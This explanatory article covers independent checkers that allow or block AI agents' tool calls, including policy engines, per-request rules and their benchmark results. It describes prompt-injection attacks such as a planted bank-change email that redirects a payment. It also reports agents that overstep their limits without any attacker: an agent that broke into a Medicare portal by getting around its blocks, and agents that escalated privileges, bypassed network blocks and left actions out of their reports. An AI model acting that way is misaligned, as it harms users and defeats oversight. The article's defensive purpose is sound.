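# Independent goal and policy checks on the actions of AI agents

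## How agents act and how their actions leave the user's objective

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly proposes an action, reads the result and proposes the next action. Each action is a tool call, a request to run a named function with arguments, such as send_email(recipient, body). Tool calls let an agent send mail, move money, change a database or run programs. Its errors therefore have effects outside the conversation, and some, such as a payment to a stranger's account, are hard to reverse.

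An independent check places a separate component, called a checker, between the agent and its tools to allow or refuse each proposed action before it runs. Some checkers, called policy engines, apply explicit rules to the tool call. Others, called model judges, use a second language model to assess whether the action fits the request. Both kinds need something to compare the action with, either the user's request or rules that the operator set in advance.

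### The agent loop

Take a user who writes to an agent: "Pay this month's invoice from Brightwater Plumbing and email the receipt to Alice." The invoice is for $480, and the agent has tools to read mail, send mail and make payments. A run that goes well has these steps:

1. The harness, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, hands the model the user's request and a description of each tool.
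2. The model proposes a tool call: search the mailbox for an invoice from Brightwater.
3. The harness executes the search.
4. The harness adds the result, the text of the invoice email, to the material the model works from.
5. The model proposes a payment of $480 to Brightwater Plumbing. The harness executes it and adds the receipt to the record.
6. The model proposes an email to Alice with the receipt attached. The harness sends it, and the model declares the task complete.

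*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a policy engine built at Google, describes the same cycle in general terms. At every step the model receives the request and the history of calls and results, and it either makes another call or stops.

The planner is the model that decides the agent's next action. It produces text that names a tool and fills in the arguments, but the action doesn't happen until the harness runs the function. Until then, a proposed payment, for example, is a short record with a tool name, a recipient and an amount. A checker can inspect this record while the payment can still be stopped. Before the record exists, the checker would have only the planner's description of the planned action.

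How much a checker can learn from the record depends on the tool. A payment call lists the recipient and the amount in separate fields. A call to a shell, a program that runs typed commands, may contain a whole script that reads files and posts data to a website. The shell call is much harder to judge, even though both calls pass through the same point in the loop.

### Two causes of drift

Drift is the departure of an agent's actions from the user's objective. It can start with an attacker or with the agent's own error.

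An attacker can divert an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent will read so that the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose the mailbox in the Brightwater example also holds an email saying that Brightwater has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent reads it alongside the invoice and proposes to send the $480 to that account. The tool and the amount are right, and only the account is wrong. Any content that the user or operator did not write is untrusted, including web pages, incoming email and calendar invitations, but an agent that reads none of it is of little use. Tiffany and colleagues judge that even the best current safeguards remain vulnerable to such attacks.

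Security practitioners treat this as a leading concern. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) puts "Agent Goal Hijack" first and gives the example of hidden prompts that made office assistants leak data. The launch post numbers the risks without stating that the order reflects severity, so first place is weak evidence that hijacking does the most damage. The tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", covers misaligned and self-directed action, which needs no outside manipulation.

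The second kind of drift is unprompted. In another bad run of the Brightwater task, nobody has planted anything. The agent pays the right company the right amount but then sends the receipt to Alice and the rest of her team, perhaps because an earlier message about plumbing went to all of them. Tiffany and colleagues list the usual forms of unprompted drift: over a long task, an agent may lose track of its objective, misread what a tool returned, or improvise a workaround the user never wanted.

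The two Brightwater failures look much the same to a checker. Each is a well-formed call to a tool that the task requires, but with an argument outside the scope of the request, meaning the tools, recipients, resources and amounts that the request covers. A filter that searches incoming mail for planted instructions might prevent the redirected payment, but the run with the over-shared receipt contains no planted instructions. A check on the action itself can in principle catch both failures without identifying their causes.

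A check needs information about the user's task. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money. Calling it is proper if the user asked the agent to refund someone, but theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule must either allow the call in both cases or forbid it in both, so many designs generate new rules from each request.

### Overstepping without an attacker

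According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), an OpenAI agent looking for statistics in June 2026 gained unauthorised access to Medicare's reporting portal and reached both public and non-public files. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal holds aggregate figures on matters such as spending.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed chronology, drawing on emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, at around 4 or 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare portal. (Reports in September gave the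 date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.) It discovered that the server would run commands sent through the portal's public interface without a login. By OpenAI's account, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Neither OpenAI nor the government has identified anyone who planted instructions. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. He also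 described the agent's dealings with other Australian sites, including the Institute's, as entirely normal, which is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt to access non-public data in the later chronology. Much of what the public knows about the agent's individual steps comes from OpenAI's own review.

That review covered billions of past runs. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, and the company emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. Searching old logs can find a run like this one, but it cannot stop the agent from opening the files. A checker that checked each action before it ran could have stopped it, but a simple rule such as a list of permitted websites would not have been enough, because the harmful requests went to a site that a researcher on medical spending has good reason to visit. The checker would have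 had to examine the requests' contents or detect that a question about spending does not justify writing files to a government server.

A single incident does not show how common a problem is. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents behave after an ordinary error when no adversary is present. It defines an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error. The agents ran inside software containers that simulated seven such errors. Four were local: a missing file, a missing software component, a file without read permission, and a file that only an administrator may open. Three came from the web: a page that does not exist, a page without the requested details, and a site that rejects requests because they arrive too fast. The researchers tested five agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex and, in a small pilot, Anthropic's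 Claude Code, with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and the affected runs averaged two each. The observed behaviours fall into five groups. A checker on tool calls can see most of them, but not all, because some of the harm is in what the agent writes to the user.

| Group in Jha and colleagues | What the agents did | Visible in a tool call? |
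|---|---|---|
| Scope overreach | Searched, probed or scraped files and websites that the task did not involve | Yes |
| Misleading reporting | Claimed results that they did not have | No, it appears in the final message |
| Unauthorised outreach | Contacted outsiders, for instance by email | Yes |
| Boundary subversion | Weakened or went around access controls, or told the user how to do so | Yes, except for the advice |
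| Unauthorised access and disclosure | Opened protected or private material and revealed it | The access yes, the disclosure not always |

Individual runs show how the error grows. In one, a site kept refusing an agent's requests for a dataset because it had sent too many. The agent tried archives, a third-party proxy and the site's list of pages. It then came across the owner's résumé, took the email address from it and, without being asked to, emailed the owner for a copy of the file. It was still searching the owner's code repositories when time ran out. In another run, the data file did not exist, but a different address returned an ordinary web page. The agent parsed the page's code as though it were the data, produced meaningless statistics and reported success. A third agent lacked permission to read a local file. It found that it could act as administrator and dumped the machine's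 entire environment, which exposed the protected value and an unrelated access key.

Users would often not have learned of these behaviours. Across all models and agent systems, the agents disclosed only 51% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final reports, and they omitted 41% of those they had carried out successfully. With GPT-5 as the planner, the agents attempted between 74% and 98% of the unsafe behaviours in their plans, depending on the agent system, and between 58% and 85% of the attempts succeeded. Longer reasoning by the model did not lower the rate. Five of the thirteen specific behaviours became steadily more common from weaker to stronger OpenAI models, although Jha and colleagues caution that they had few runs for models other than GPT-5.

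The 65% figure covers only runs in which the experimenters had made something fail, so it does not estimate how often agents misbehave in everyday use. In several scenarios the file the user wanted did not exist, and the only correct outcome was to give up and say so. A language model graded the runs. Human experts agreed with its labels for the type of behaviour in 96.5% of the cases they checked and with its severity ratings in 89.2%. A second model from another company agreed with it 82% of the time on whether a run contained a meltdown. The most persuasive evidence is the comparison with runs of the same tasks without the error. In 406 successful runs of this kind, the same grading found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

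Runs with errors took two to three times as many steps as normal ones, and runs with meltdowns were longer still, so in a preliminary analysis Jha and colleagues tested having the harness stop an agent after a set number of steps. This prevented meltdowns but left a lot of work unfinished. A step limit applies regardless of what the steps are. The researchers also point out that existing defences for agents were designed with attackers in mind, and that their value against accidents is unclear.

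### The reference monitor

In computer security, a component that checks each action before it happens is called a reference monitor. The term dates from work for the US Air Force in the early 1970s, and operating systems apply the idea whenever a program tries to open a file. A reference monitor must check every action, with no way to bypass it, and be safe from tampering. The classic definition also requires it to be small enough for people to examine thoroughly, which a checker built on a large language model cannot be.

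It is hard to ensure that every action an agent takes goes through a checker. If the Brightwater agent has a payment tool that passes through the checker and also a shell with internet access, it can write a script that calls the bank directly and bypasses the checker. Tiffany and colleagues state that their design assumes nothing can bypass the harness and the check covers every proposed call, so whoever deploys such a system has to ensure that both conditions hold.

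The meltdown experiments suggest that agents will find the gaps without an attacker guiding them. In the GPT-5 runs, Jha and colleagues counted 66 cases in which an agent raised its own privileges and 13 in which it changed access controls. In the Claude Code pilot, an agent at first stopped when it met a network block. Then, under a setting that makes it persist until it reaches its goal, it went around the block by two other routes and saved the working method to a memory that later agents would read. A checker whose rules are in a file the agent can edit would be exposed to the same behaviour.

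An attacker may also be able to change the rules without touching any file, if a model writes or applies them and the attacker's text reaches that model. Tiffany and colleagues treat a policy that an adversary controls as equivalent to no policy, and they let the model that writes the rules read only the user's request and the tools' documentation.

It helps to separate the component that decides from the one that enforces. The deciding component takes a proposed call and returns a verdict. It may be a few lines of code, a set of rules or a model judge, and operators can replace it or adjust it to the task. The enforcing component holds the call and releases it only on a favourable verdict. It should be plain code with no discretion, even over what happens when no verdict arrives. For a payment, the safe default is to keep holding. In the redirected Brightwater run, the deciding component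 has to detect that the account does not belong to Brightwater, and the enforcing component has to hold the $480 in the meantime.

Either component can fail while the other works. A model judge may approve a payment to the wrong account, and the enforcing code will then send the money. A correct refusal also has no effect if the system only logs it. The Medicare portal failed at enforcement. It correctly refused the agent's requests for certain information, but the server behind it would still run commands that arrived by another path.

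### Two benchmarks

Researchers test checkers on benchmarks, which are collections of simulated tasks. AgentDojo pairs short user tasks with attacker goals in a simulated office, chat workspace, bank and travel service. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while a file the agent must read contains an instruction to send money elsewhere. Code inspects the simulated environment and records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Both scores matter because a checker that refused every call would stop every attack but also prevent the agent from completing any task. A false alarm is a refusal of an action that served the user's request.

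τ-bench (the Greek letter tau) has no attacker. The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, a language model plays the customer, and a written policy sets out, for example, which bookings the agent may cancel and who may have a refund. The score depends on whether the company's database ends up in the state that a correct handling of the case would have produced. An agent can fail by misunderstanding the customer or by giving in to a request that the policy forbids.

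The redirected Brightwater payment is close to a standard AgentDojo case. The receipt that went to the whole team fits neither benchmark well, because no attacker caused it and no written rule forbade it. It was a mistake only because the user's request named Alice and nobody else.

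## Turning the user's request into rules

To block the email to Alice's whole team, a checker needs a standard that allows only Alice as a recipient. That standard can come from fixed rules that an organisation sets for every task, new rules that a model writes for each request, or the user's own words, which the checker compares directly with each action.

A fixed rule can cap payments at $1,000 or forbid the deletion of records, but it contains nothing about today's task. A rule that a model writes for the request can name Alice, but its accuracy depends on how well the model understood the request, and it can include only facts the model had when it wrote the rule. The user's own words keep their full meaning, so "this month's invoice" still refers to one particular invoice. However, code cannot evaluate such a phrase, so a model judge has to interpret it again at every action and can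 get it wrong.

### Fixed rules in production

Companies can already buy checkers that apply fixed rules to agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced one in March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools and blocks every call that no rule permits. Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access decisions.

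AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the design first-hand. A Cedar rule specifies who may call which tool and under what conditions. One example permits a bulk discount if the customer has platinum status and orders at least 50 items, unless the order contains limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's status comes from a login token that the planner cannot alter, while the quantity and product types come from the planner's tool call. If any rule forbids a call, it is blocked, even if another rule permits it.

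Customers can also describe a rule in ordinary language, such as Amazon's example of blocking refunds above $1,000, and have a model translate it into Cedar. Software then checks that the draft refers to real tools and arguments, and looks for logical errors. For example, a rule might permit nothing because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, or permit everything because it requires a quantity "at least 100 or below 100".

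These tests cannot detect a well-formed rule that means something other than what its author wanted. AWS claims they greatly improve the drafts' accuracy but gives no figure. *AutoCedar* (2026) measured a similar method. When a model wrote 200 Cedar policies directly, 66.0% were equivalent to the reference policy. When the system first set a formal target and then returned each failed check to the model, the share rose to 89.0%.

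Cedar also keeps no memory between decisions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents, because the right next action often depends on what they did before. A rule can cap each refund at $1,000, but without an outside record of past refunds, it cannot stop an agent from issuing ten refunds of $900.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, call refusing tool calls by default the most critical pattern for securing agents. AWS sells a product that does this, so its endorsement is not independent. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that Amazon prefers automated permission policies to human approval for its own agents. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon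 ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, his reasoning is that people who approve an agent's actions many times a minute gradually stop paying attention.

### Compiling a written policy

Many organisations already have their rules in prose, in a staff handbook or a refund policy. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns such a document into checks on tool calls. It works in four steps:

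1. Code splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It must pick each rule's condition from a list that a person prepared for the domain. The model does this five times, and only candidates that a majority of the runs produce can reach the final set.
3. Code tests each candidate against the tools' published descriptions and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
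4. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the clause it enforces.

For example, the airline clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that forbids the flight-update tool while the booking is in basic economy. When the agent runs, code evaluates the rules in microseconds without calling a model. The code uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent that has read a planted claim that "the user has approved this transfer" cannot pass it on as a fact.

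The third step was essential. The model turned a clause about authenticating the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete. This included the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past authentication.

Another test compares the names of the arguments a condition reads with the published names of the arguments the tool accepts. If the two lists have nothing in common, the rule cannot work. For example, a condition might check whether the value in the field "recipient" is unknown to the user. If the model attaches that condition to a tool where the same field is named "channel", the condition has no value to check.

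When a rule's argument is missing, the effect depends on how the programmer treats the missing value. In the customer-service version of NOMOS, the rule blocks the tool permanently, which an operator will soon notice. In the version for AgentDojo, a prohibition counts as false when its argument is missing, so the rule never blocks a call and no error appears. In the logs, it looks the same as a sound rule that has had nothing to block. The compiler repairs such a rule by substituting a broader condition that checks any field naming a target. On AgentDojo's chat tasks, the repair reduced the attacks that led to an executed call from 15 of 105 to none. It also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the broader condition refuses targets that the agent legitimately found by reading.

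Yu and colleagues tested the compiler on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Structural faults affected 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the shop candidates. In a separate test with every check switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

| | Airline, no checker | Airline, NOMOS | Shop, no checker | NOMOS, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
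| State-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed on a single attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The researchers counted violations with a separate, hand-written rule set to avoid grading the compiled rules against themselves. The high starting figures depend partly on a strict reading that requires a separate confirmation for every change. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the rates without a checker fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and NOMOS still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the checker. Neither difference in single-attempt success is statistically significant.

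A rule can pass every structural test and still be wrong. One telecom policy said to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the error by replaying the rule over recorded runs. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful ones. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a newer AWS service that similarly shows an organisation which recorded calls a proposed rule would block before anyone accepts the rule.

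### Why a general assistant needs rules for each request

An airline's service agent does the same few jobs, so one set of rules can cover them. A general assistant may be asked to pay a company on Monday and summarise the inbox on Tuesday. A rule that always permits payments would allow one on Tuesday that the user never requested, while a rule that always forbids them would block the one requested on Monday. Conditions on the amount or the payee help, but a checker can't tell from a payment's details alone whether the user asked for it.

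Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose having a model write rules for each request. Their framework, Conseca, gives the model the request, the tool documentation, some example policies and any context the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, this context included the date, the user's name, email addresses, and file and folder names. The model writes the rules once, before the planner starts. For each function, the model states whether it may run, what patterns its arguments must match and why. Ordinary code then checks each proposed action against the patterns.

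In one of the paper's own examples, the user asks the agent to get unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The resulting rules forbid deleting email and allow sending it only from Alice, to addresses at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject line. The subject rule would block a reply headed "Re: server down", however urgent the matter. The recipient rule accepts any address at the company, although the reason given for it limits recipients to people on the user's list of work addresses. Conseca relies on expert review to catch such mismatches.

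The prototype ran 20 email and file tasks, five times each, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the planner:

| Rules | Average tasks completed (of 20) | Refused inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, everything allowed except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, no changes allowed | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The results in the last column come from a single planted email, which asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails". The completion figures are good evidence that neither kind of fixed rule suits a general assistant, but a test with one planted email provides little evidence of how well Conseca would resist a determined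 attacker.

### Rules that change during the task

Conseca's rules stay the same once the planner starts, but *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets rules change as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules permit only a search for that email. After reading the list, the agent finds that it must summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. This requires tools that the first rules did not allow, so a model proposes allowing them. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

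A planted instruction can also lead the model to propose new permissions, so Progent compares the old and new rules before applying a change. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing P refused. Any other change is an expansion. To tell them apart, an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for a call that P′ allows and P refuses. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model might propose allowing the send-email tool, but the solver would identify the change as an expansion.

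On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both planner and rule writer, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark with planted instructions, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the rules to imitate a careless user, so the results measure how well the model resisted manipulation but not the protection from refusing expansions. On AgentDojo, the first rules without updates reduced the share to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so that review would not have interrupted the user often.

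### What the rule writer may read

The first rules worked well partly because the model that wrote them had not yet read anything an attacker could have planted. Progent's updates lack that protection, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in tool results may cause the updates to loosen the rules.

The safest rule writer reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, as in Google's Sapien. Conseca is slightly more permissive. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that an email address can be long enough to contain instructions, and they let the developer decide which addresses to trust. File names carry a similar risk if the agent saves attachments under names the sender chose. Progent's first rules come from the request and the tool list alone. Its later updates use tool results, but the model must first decide,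 without seeing the latest result, whether an update is needed.

Tool descriptions are safe only if the operator has vetted them. Shi and colleagues found that most of the remaining successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Even a person would have struggled to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

Isolation also makes some requests hard to turn into rules. If the user writes "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the rule writer cannot determine what those tasks are. It must either guess which tools they need or leave the agent unable to do them.

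### Rules for the Brightwater request

A rule writer could produce the following rules from the tool descriptions, a trusted address book, and the request to pay Brightwater's invoice and email the receipt to Alice.

| Tool | Rule | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Allow | Which messages are genuine |
| Make a payment | Allow if the payee is Brightwater Plumbing | The account number and the amount |
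| Send mail | Allow if Alice's address is the only recipient | Which Alice, if the address book lists two |
| Any other tool | Refuse | Nothing |

These rules stop the email to Alice's team, but the payment rule is too broad. Because the user's request doesn't include an account number, the rule allows the redirected payment if the agent names Brightwater Plumbing as the payee and gives the attacker's account number.

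A Progent-style update could fill in the account number after the agent reads the mail, but the agent would find one number in the invoice and another in the fake notice about a change of bank. If the model picks the wrong one, the new rule permits payments only to the attacker. Because the old rule permitted any account, the new rule is narrower, and the solver would accept it without anyone's approval. Choosing the right number requires tracking where each value came from.

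Yu and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller model, Google's Gemma 4. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. Of the 16 attacks that still succeeded, 12 occurred in two tasks, one asking the agent to pay a bill "like last month" and the other asking it to pay a bill in a named file. Neither request contained the account number. NOMOS stopped every payment to the attacker with a fixed rule that allowed payments only to payees the user had named or paid before.

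That fixed rule was too strict for the task with the bill in a file. The legitimate account number also appeared only in the file, so NOMOS refused the payment the user wanted. It would also refuse to pay a first invoice from Brightwater. In other cases the rule was too permissive, and in 8 of 288 attack runs it let the agent divert a payment to someone the user had paid before.

Rules that are too tight also make an agent complete fewer tasks when nobody is attacking it. In the same comparison, success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5% with Progent and to 70.8% with NOMOS, although 16 tasks are too few to show that the two systems differ. The researchers were testing their own system, and they wrote its banking policy because AgentDojo supplies none. They also revised the policy once after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks.

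An organisation can combine fixed rules with rules for each request. Progent applies the fixed rules first and checks the request's rules only if no fixed rule allows or forbids the call. A fixed prohibition therefore holds whatever the user asks for, but a fixed permission to make payments would also override the narrower rule for Brightwater. The fixed rules should permit only harmless actions and leave other permissions to the request's rules.

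### Ambiguous requests

The request "Handle my inbox" doesn't specify an action, recipient or amount. If the rules permit only reading and sorting, the agent cannot answer any messages. If they also permit replies, deletions and payments, they won't stop the agent from following a planted instruction to do any of these. A better rule writer would not solve this, because the missing details are in the emails, many of which outsiders wrote. Keeping the user's own words would not solve it either, because paying a fake invoice can look like handling the inbox. Shi and colleagues list ambiguous requests among the limits of their system.

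The missing information has to come from the user. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes how a workplace assistant could obtain it. An employee asks the assistant to get her access to a dashboard, but doesn't specify what it may do to get that access. The system identifies her account and the dashboard, asks her which one she means if two match, and shows her the exact request it will submit. Her confirmation authorises that one submission and expires if unused. Vuppala had seen the alternative in testing. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the access request and tried to change the permissions itself.

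For the inbox, the first rules could let the agent read messages and draft replies, but require the user's confirmation before it sends a reply or pays a bill. Each confirmation supplies the recipient and the amount that the request left out. A busy inbox would require many confirmations, though, and the user may start approving them without reading, as Brandwine warned.

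## Checking recipients, amounts and order with code

Ordinary code can apply a checker's rules to a proposed call in less than a millisecond. How much the code can stop depends on what the rules can express. The least expressive rules only name tools, while the most expressive can refer to information the agent has just learned.

### Lists of permitted tools

The simplest policy is a list of the tools a task needs. For the request to pay Brightwater's invoice and email the receipt to Alice, the list would contain the tools for searching mail, making payments and sending mail. The checker blocks calls to any other tool, such as one that deletes files, but it does not check the arguments of the calls it allows. The agent could therefore pay the $480 to Brightwater, to the account in the fake notice about a change of bank, or to anyone else.

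Tool lists still do well on AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, had a model choose the tools for each task before the agent read any untrusted content. Attacks on GPT-4o then succeeded in 7.5% of cases. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputed this rate from published logs for 76 of the tasks and got 6.5%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with the list (69.7%) as without it (67.1%). In the same logs, attacks succeeded in 7.9% of cases when a classifier looked for planted instructions, but the agent then completed only 42.1% of ordinary tasks.

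Much of this success comes from the benchmark's choice of tasks. In many of them, the user only wants the agent to read something, while the attacker needs it to send or change something, so the list of permitted tools leaves out the one the attacker needs. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. The same is true of the redirected Brightwater payment. *ToolFence* (2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks where the agent passes an argument the attacker chose to a permitted tool.

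*AgentDojo* also describes an attack that its tests do not cover. If a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an attacker can plant instructions for the agent to wait until a later task makes the tool needed for the attack available.

### Limits on arguments

A rule can restrict a tool's arguments as well as which tools the agent may use. But a rule writer working only from the Brightwater request can specify only the payee's name, because the account number and the amount are in an email that the agent has not read yet.

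A fixed list of approved payees closes this gap but also blocks legitimate payments to new payees. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested such a list on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two recent models. The list blocked one such payment, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. It also blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but no attack on either model had succeeded without the list, so the test shows little about its benefit.

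Tiffany and colleagues use the request "refund the person who sent me money last week" to show why tool lists and fixed argument limits are not enough. A tool list permits a payment of any amount to anyone. Argument limits set in advance do not help, because the right person and amount are unknown until the agent reads the transaction history. A suitable rule would require the agent to list the transactions first, then permit a payment only to a sender and for an amount shown in last week's entries.

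### Rules with memory

A rule of this kind is stateful, meaning that whether it allows a call depends on earlier calls and their results. AWS now offers stateful rules in the product whose Cedar rules could cap a single refund but not stop ten refunds of $900. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on what has already happened in a session. One example permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the past hour. Other conditions count earlier calls or add up their amounts, so a rule can now cap an agent's total refunds.

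The cap applies to a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. An agent that can open a new session therefore gets a new allowance. Conditions also can't cover more than the past 24 hours, so an operator who wants a monthly limit has to keep that count elsewhere.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, store the history as a graph instead of a list. When several agents work at once, a list in order of time does not show which events could have influenced an action. The graph connects two events if the same agent produced one after the other, if an agent received a message before it acted, or if a tool call led to a result. The rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. A short one is:

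`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

This rule refuses an action a if it calls a protected service and the history contains no approval for it. Datalog always reaches a single answer in finite time, which matters because the agent has to wait for the verdict. The formal guarantee assumes that the policy expresses what the user intended, so it does not cover a harmful action that the policy permits.

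*CapLite* (2026) is stricter and fixes the order of actions before the agent reads any data beyond the request and the tool documentation. A planner given only those two inputs commits to a sequence of at most ten calls, with placeholders for values that are still unknown. For Brightwater, the calls that change something would be one payment and one email. A second component fills the placeholders using read-only tools, but nothing can remove or reorder the payment and email or add another call that changes something. An audit of 25,452 test runs found no breach of these rules. However, such an agent cannot carry out a to-do list that it first has to read.

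### Sapien's rule language

Google's Sapien generates new stateful rules for each request. A model drafts the policy, and a second call to the model corrects the draft against a checklist. The policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls. The checker allows a new call if it and the calls before it form the beginning of a permitted sequence.

The notation builds on regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, with tool calls in place of letters:

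| Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a . b | a, then b | Read the inbox, then send an email |
| a + b | Either a or b | Read the inbox or the calendar |
| a* | a, any number of times | Search the web as often as necessary |
| a ∥ b | Both, with their steps interleaved in any order | Answer the mail while researching a post |

A policy can restrict an agent through the order of its actions alone. The policy "read_inbox . send_email" blocks the agent from sending an email until it has read the inbox, and from sending a second email after the first.

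A policy can store a call and its result in a variable. For example, "search_mail@mail" stores them under the name "mail". If the agent repeats the call, the variable holds a list of all the results. Later parts of the policy can test an argument with a predicate, a short Python function that takes the proposed value and returns true or false. The function may look up anything in the stored results.

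### The Brightwater request, call by call

Suppose the agent can also look up contacts. A Sapien policy for the Brightwater request could then be:

```
(find_contact@contacts + search_mail@mail)* .
make_payment(payee="Brightwater Plumbing",
             account=PREDICATE(account_on_invoice),
             amount=PREDICATE(amount_on_invoice))@payment .
send_mail(to=PREDICATE(only_alice),
          attachment=PREDICATE(is_receipt))
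```

The agent may look up contacts and search mail any number of times, then make one payment, then send one email. The predicate account_on_invoice searches the stored mail for an invoice from Brightwater's address in the contacts. It returns true only if the proposed account number is the one on that invoice. The other predicates compare the amount with the invoice, the recipient with Alice's entry in the contacts, and the attachment with the stored receipt.

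Sapien translates the policy into an automaton, a set of states and the calls that lead from one to the next. This policy needs three states, labeled Reading, Paid and Finished in the table. The mailbox holds both the real invoice and the fake notice, and the agent mistakes the notice for a real one.

| Proposed call | Verdict | State afterwards | Newly stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find contact "Brightwater Plumbing" | Allowed | Reading | Brightwater's email address |
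| Find contact "Alice" | Allowed | Reading | Alice's email address |
| Search mail for "Brightwater" | Allowed | Reading | The invoice ($480, account ending 204) and the notice (account ending 771) |
| Pay Brightwater Plumbing $480, account ending 771 | Refused | Reading | Nothing |
| Pay Brightwater Plumbing $480, account ending 204 | Allowed | Paid | The receipt |
| Email the receipt to Alice | Allowed | Finished | The sent message |

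Before each call, the checker looks for a transition out of the current state that matches the tool and satisfies the predicates. It stores a result and moves to the next state only after a permitted tool has returned. The refused payment therefore leaves the automaton in Reading, and the agent can try again. The agent receives a message that identifies the account number as the problem and includes the source code of the failed predicate. In the Paid state, the policy has no transition for a second payment, and an email to Alice's whole team would fail the recipient test.

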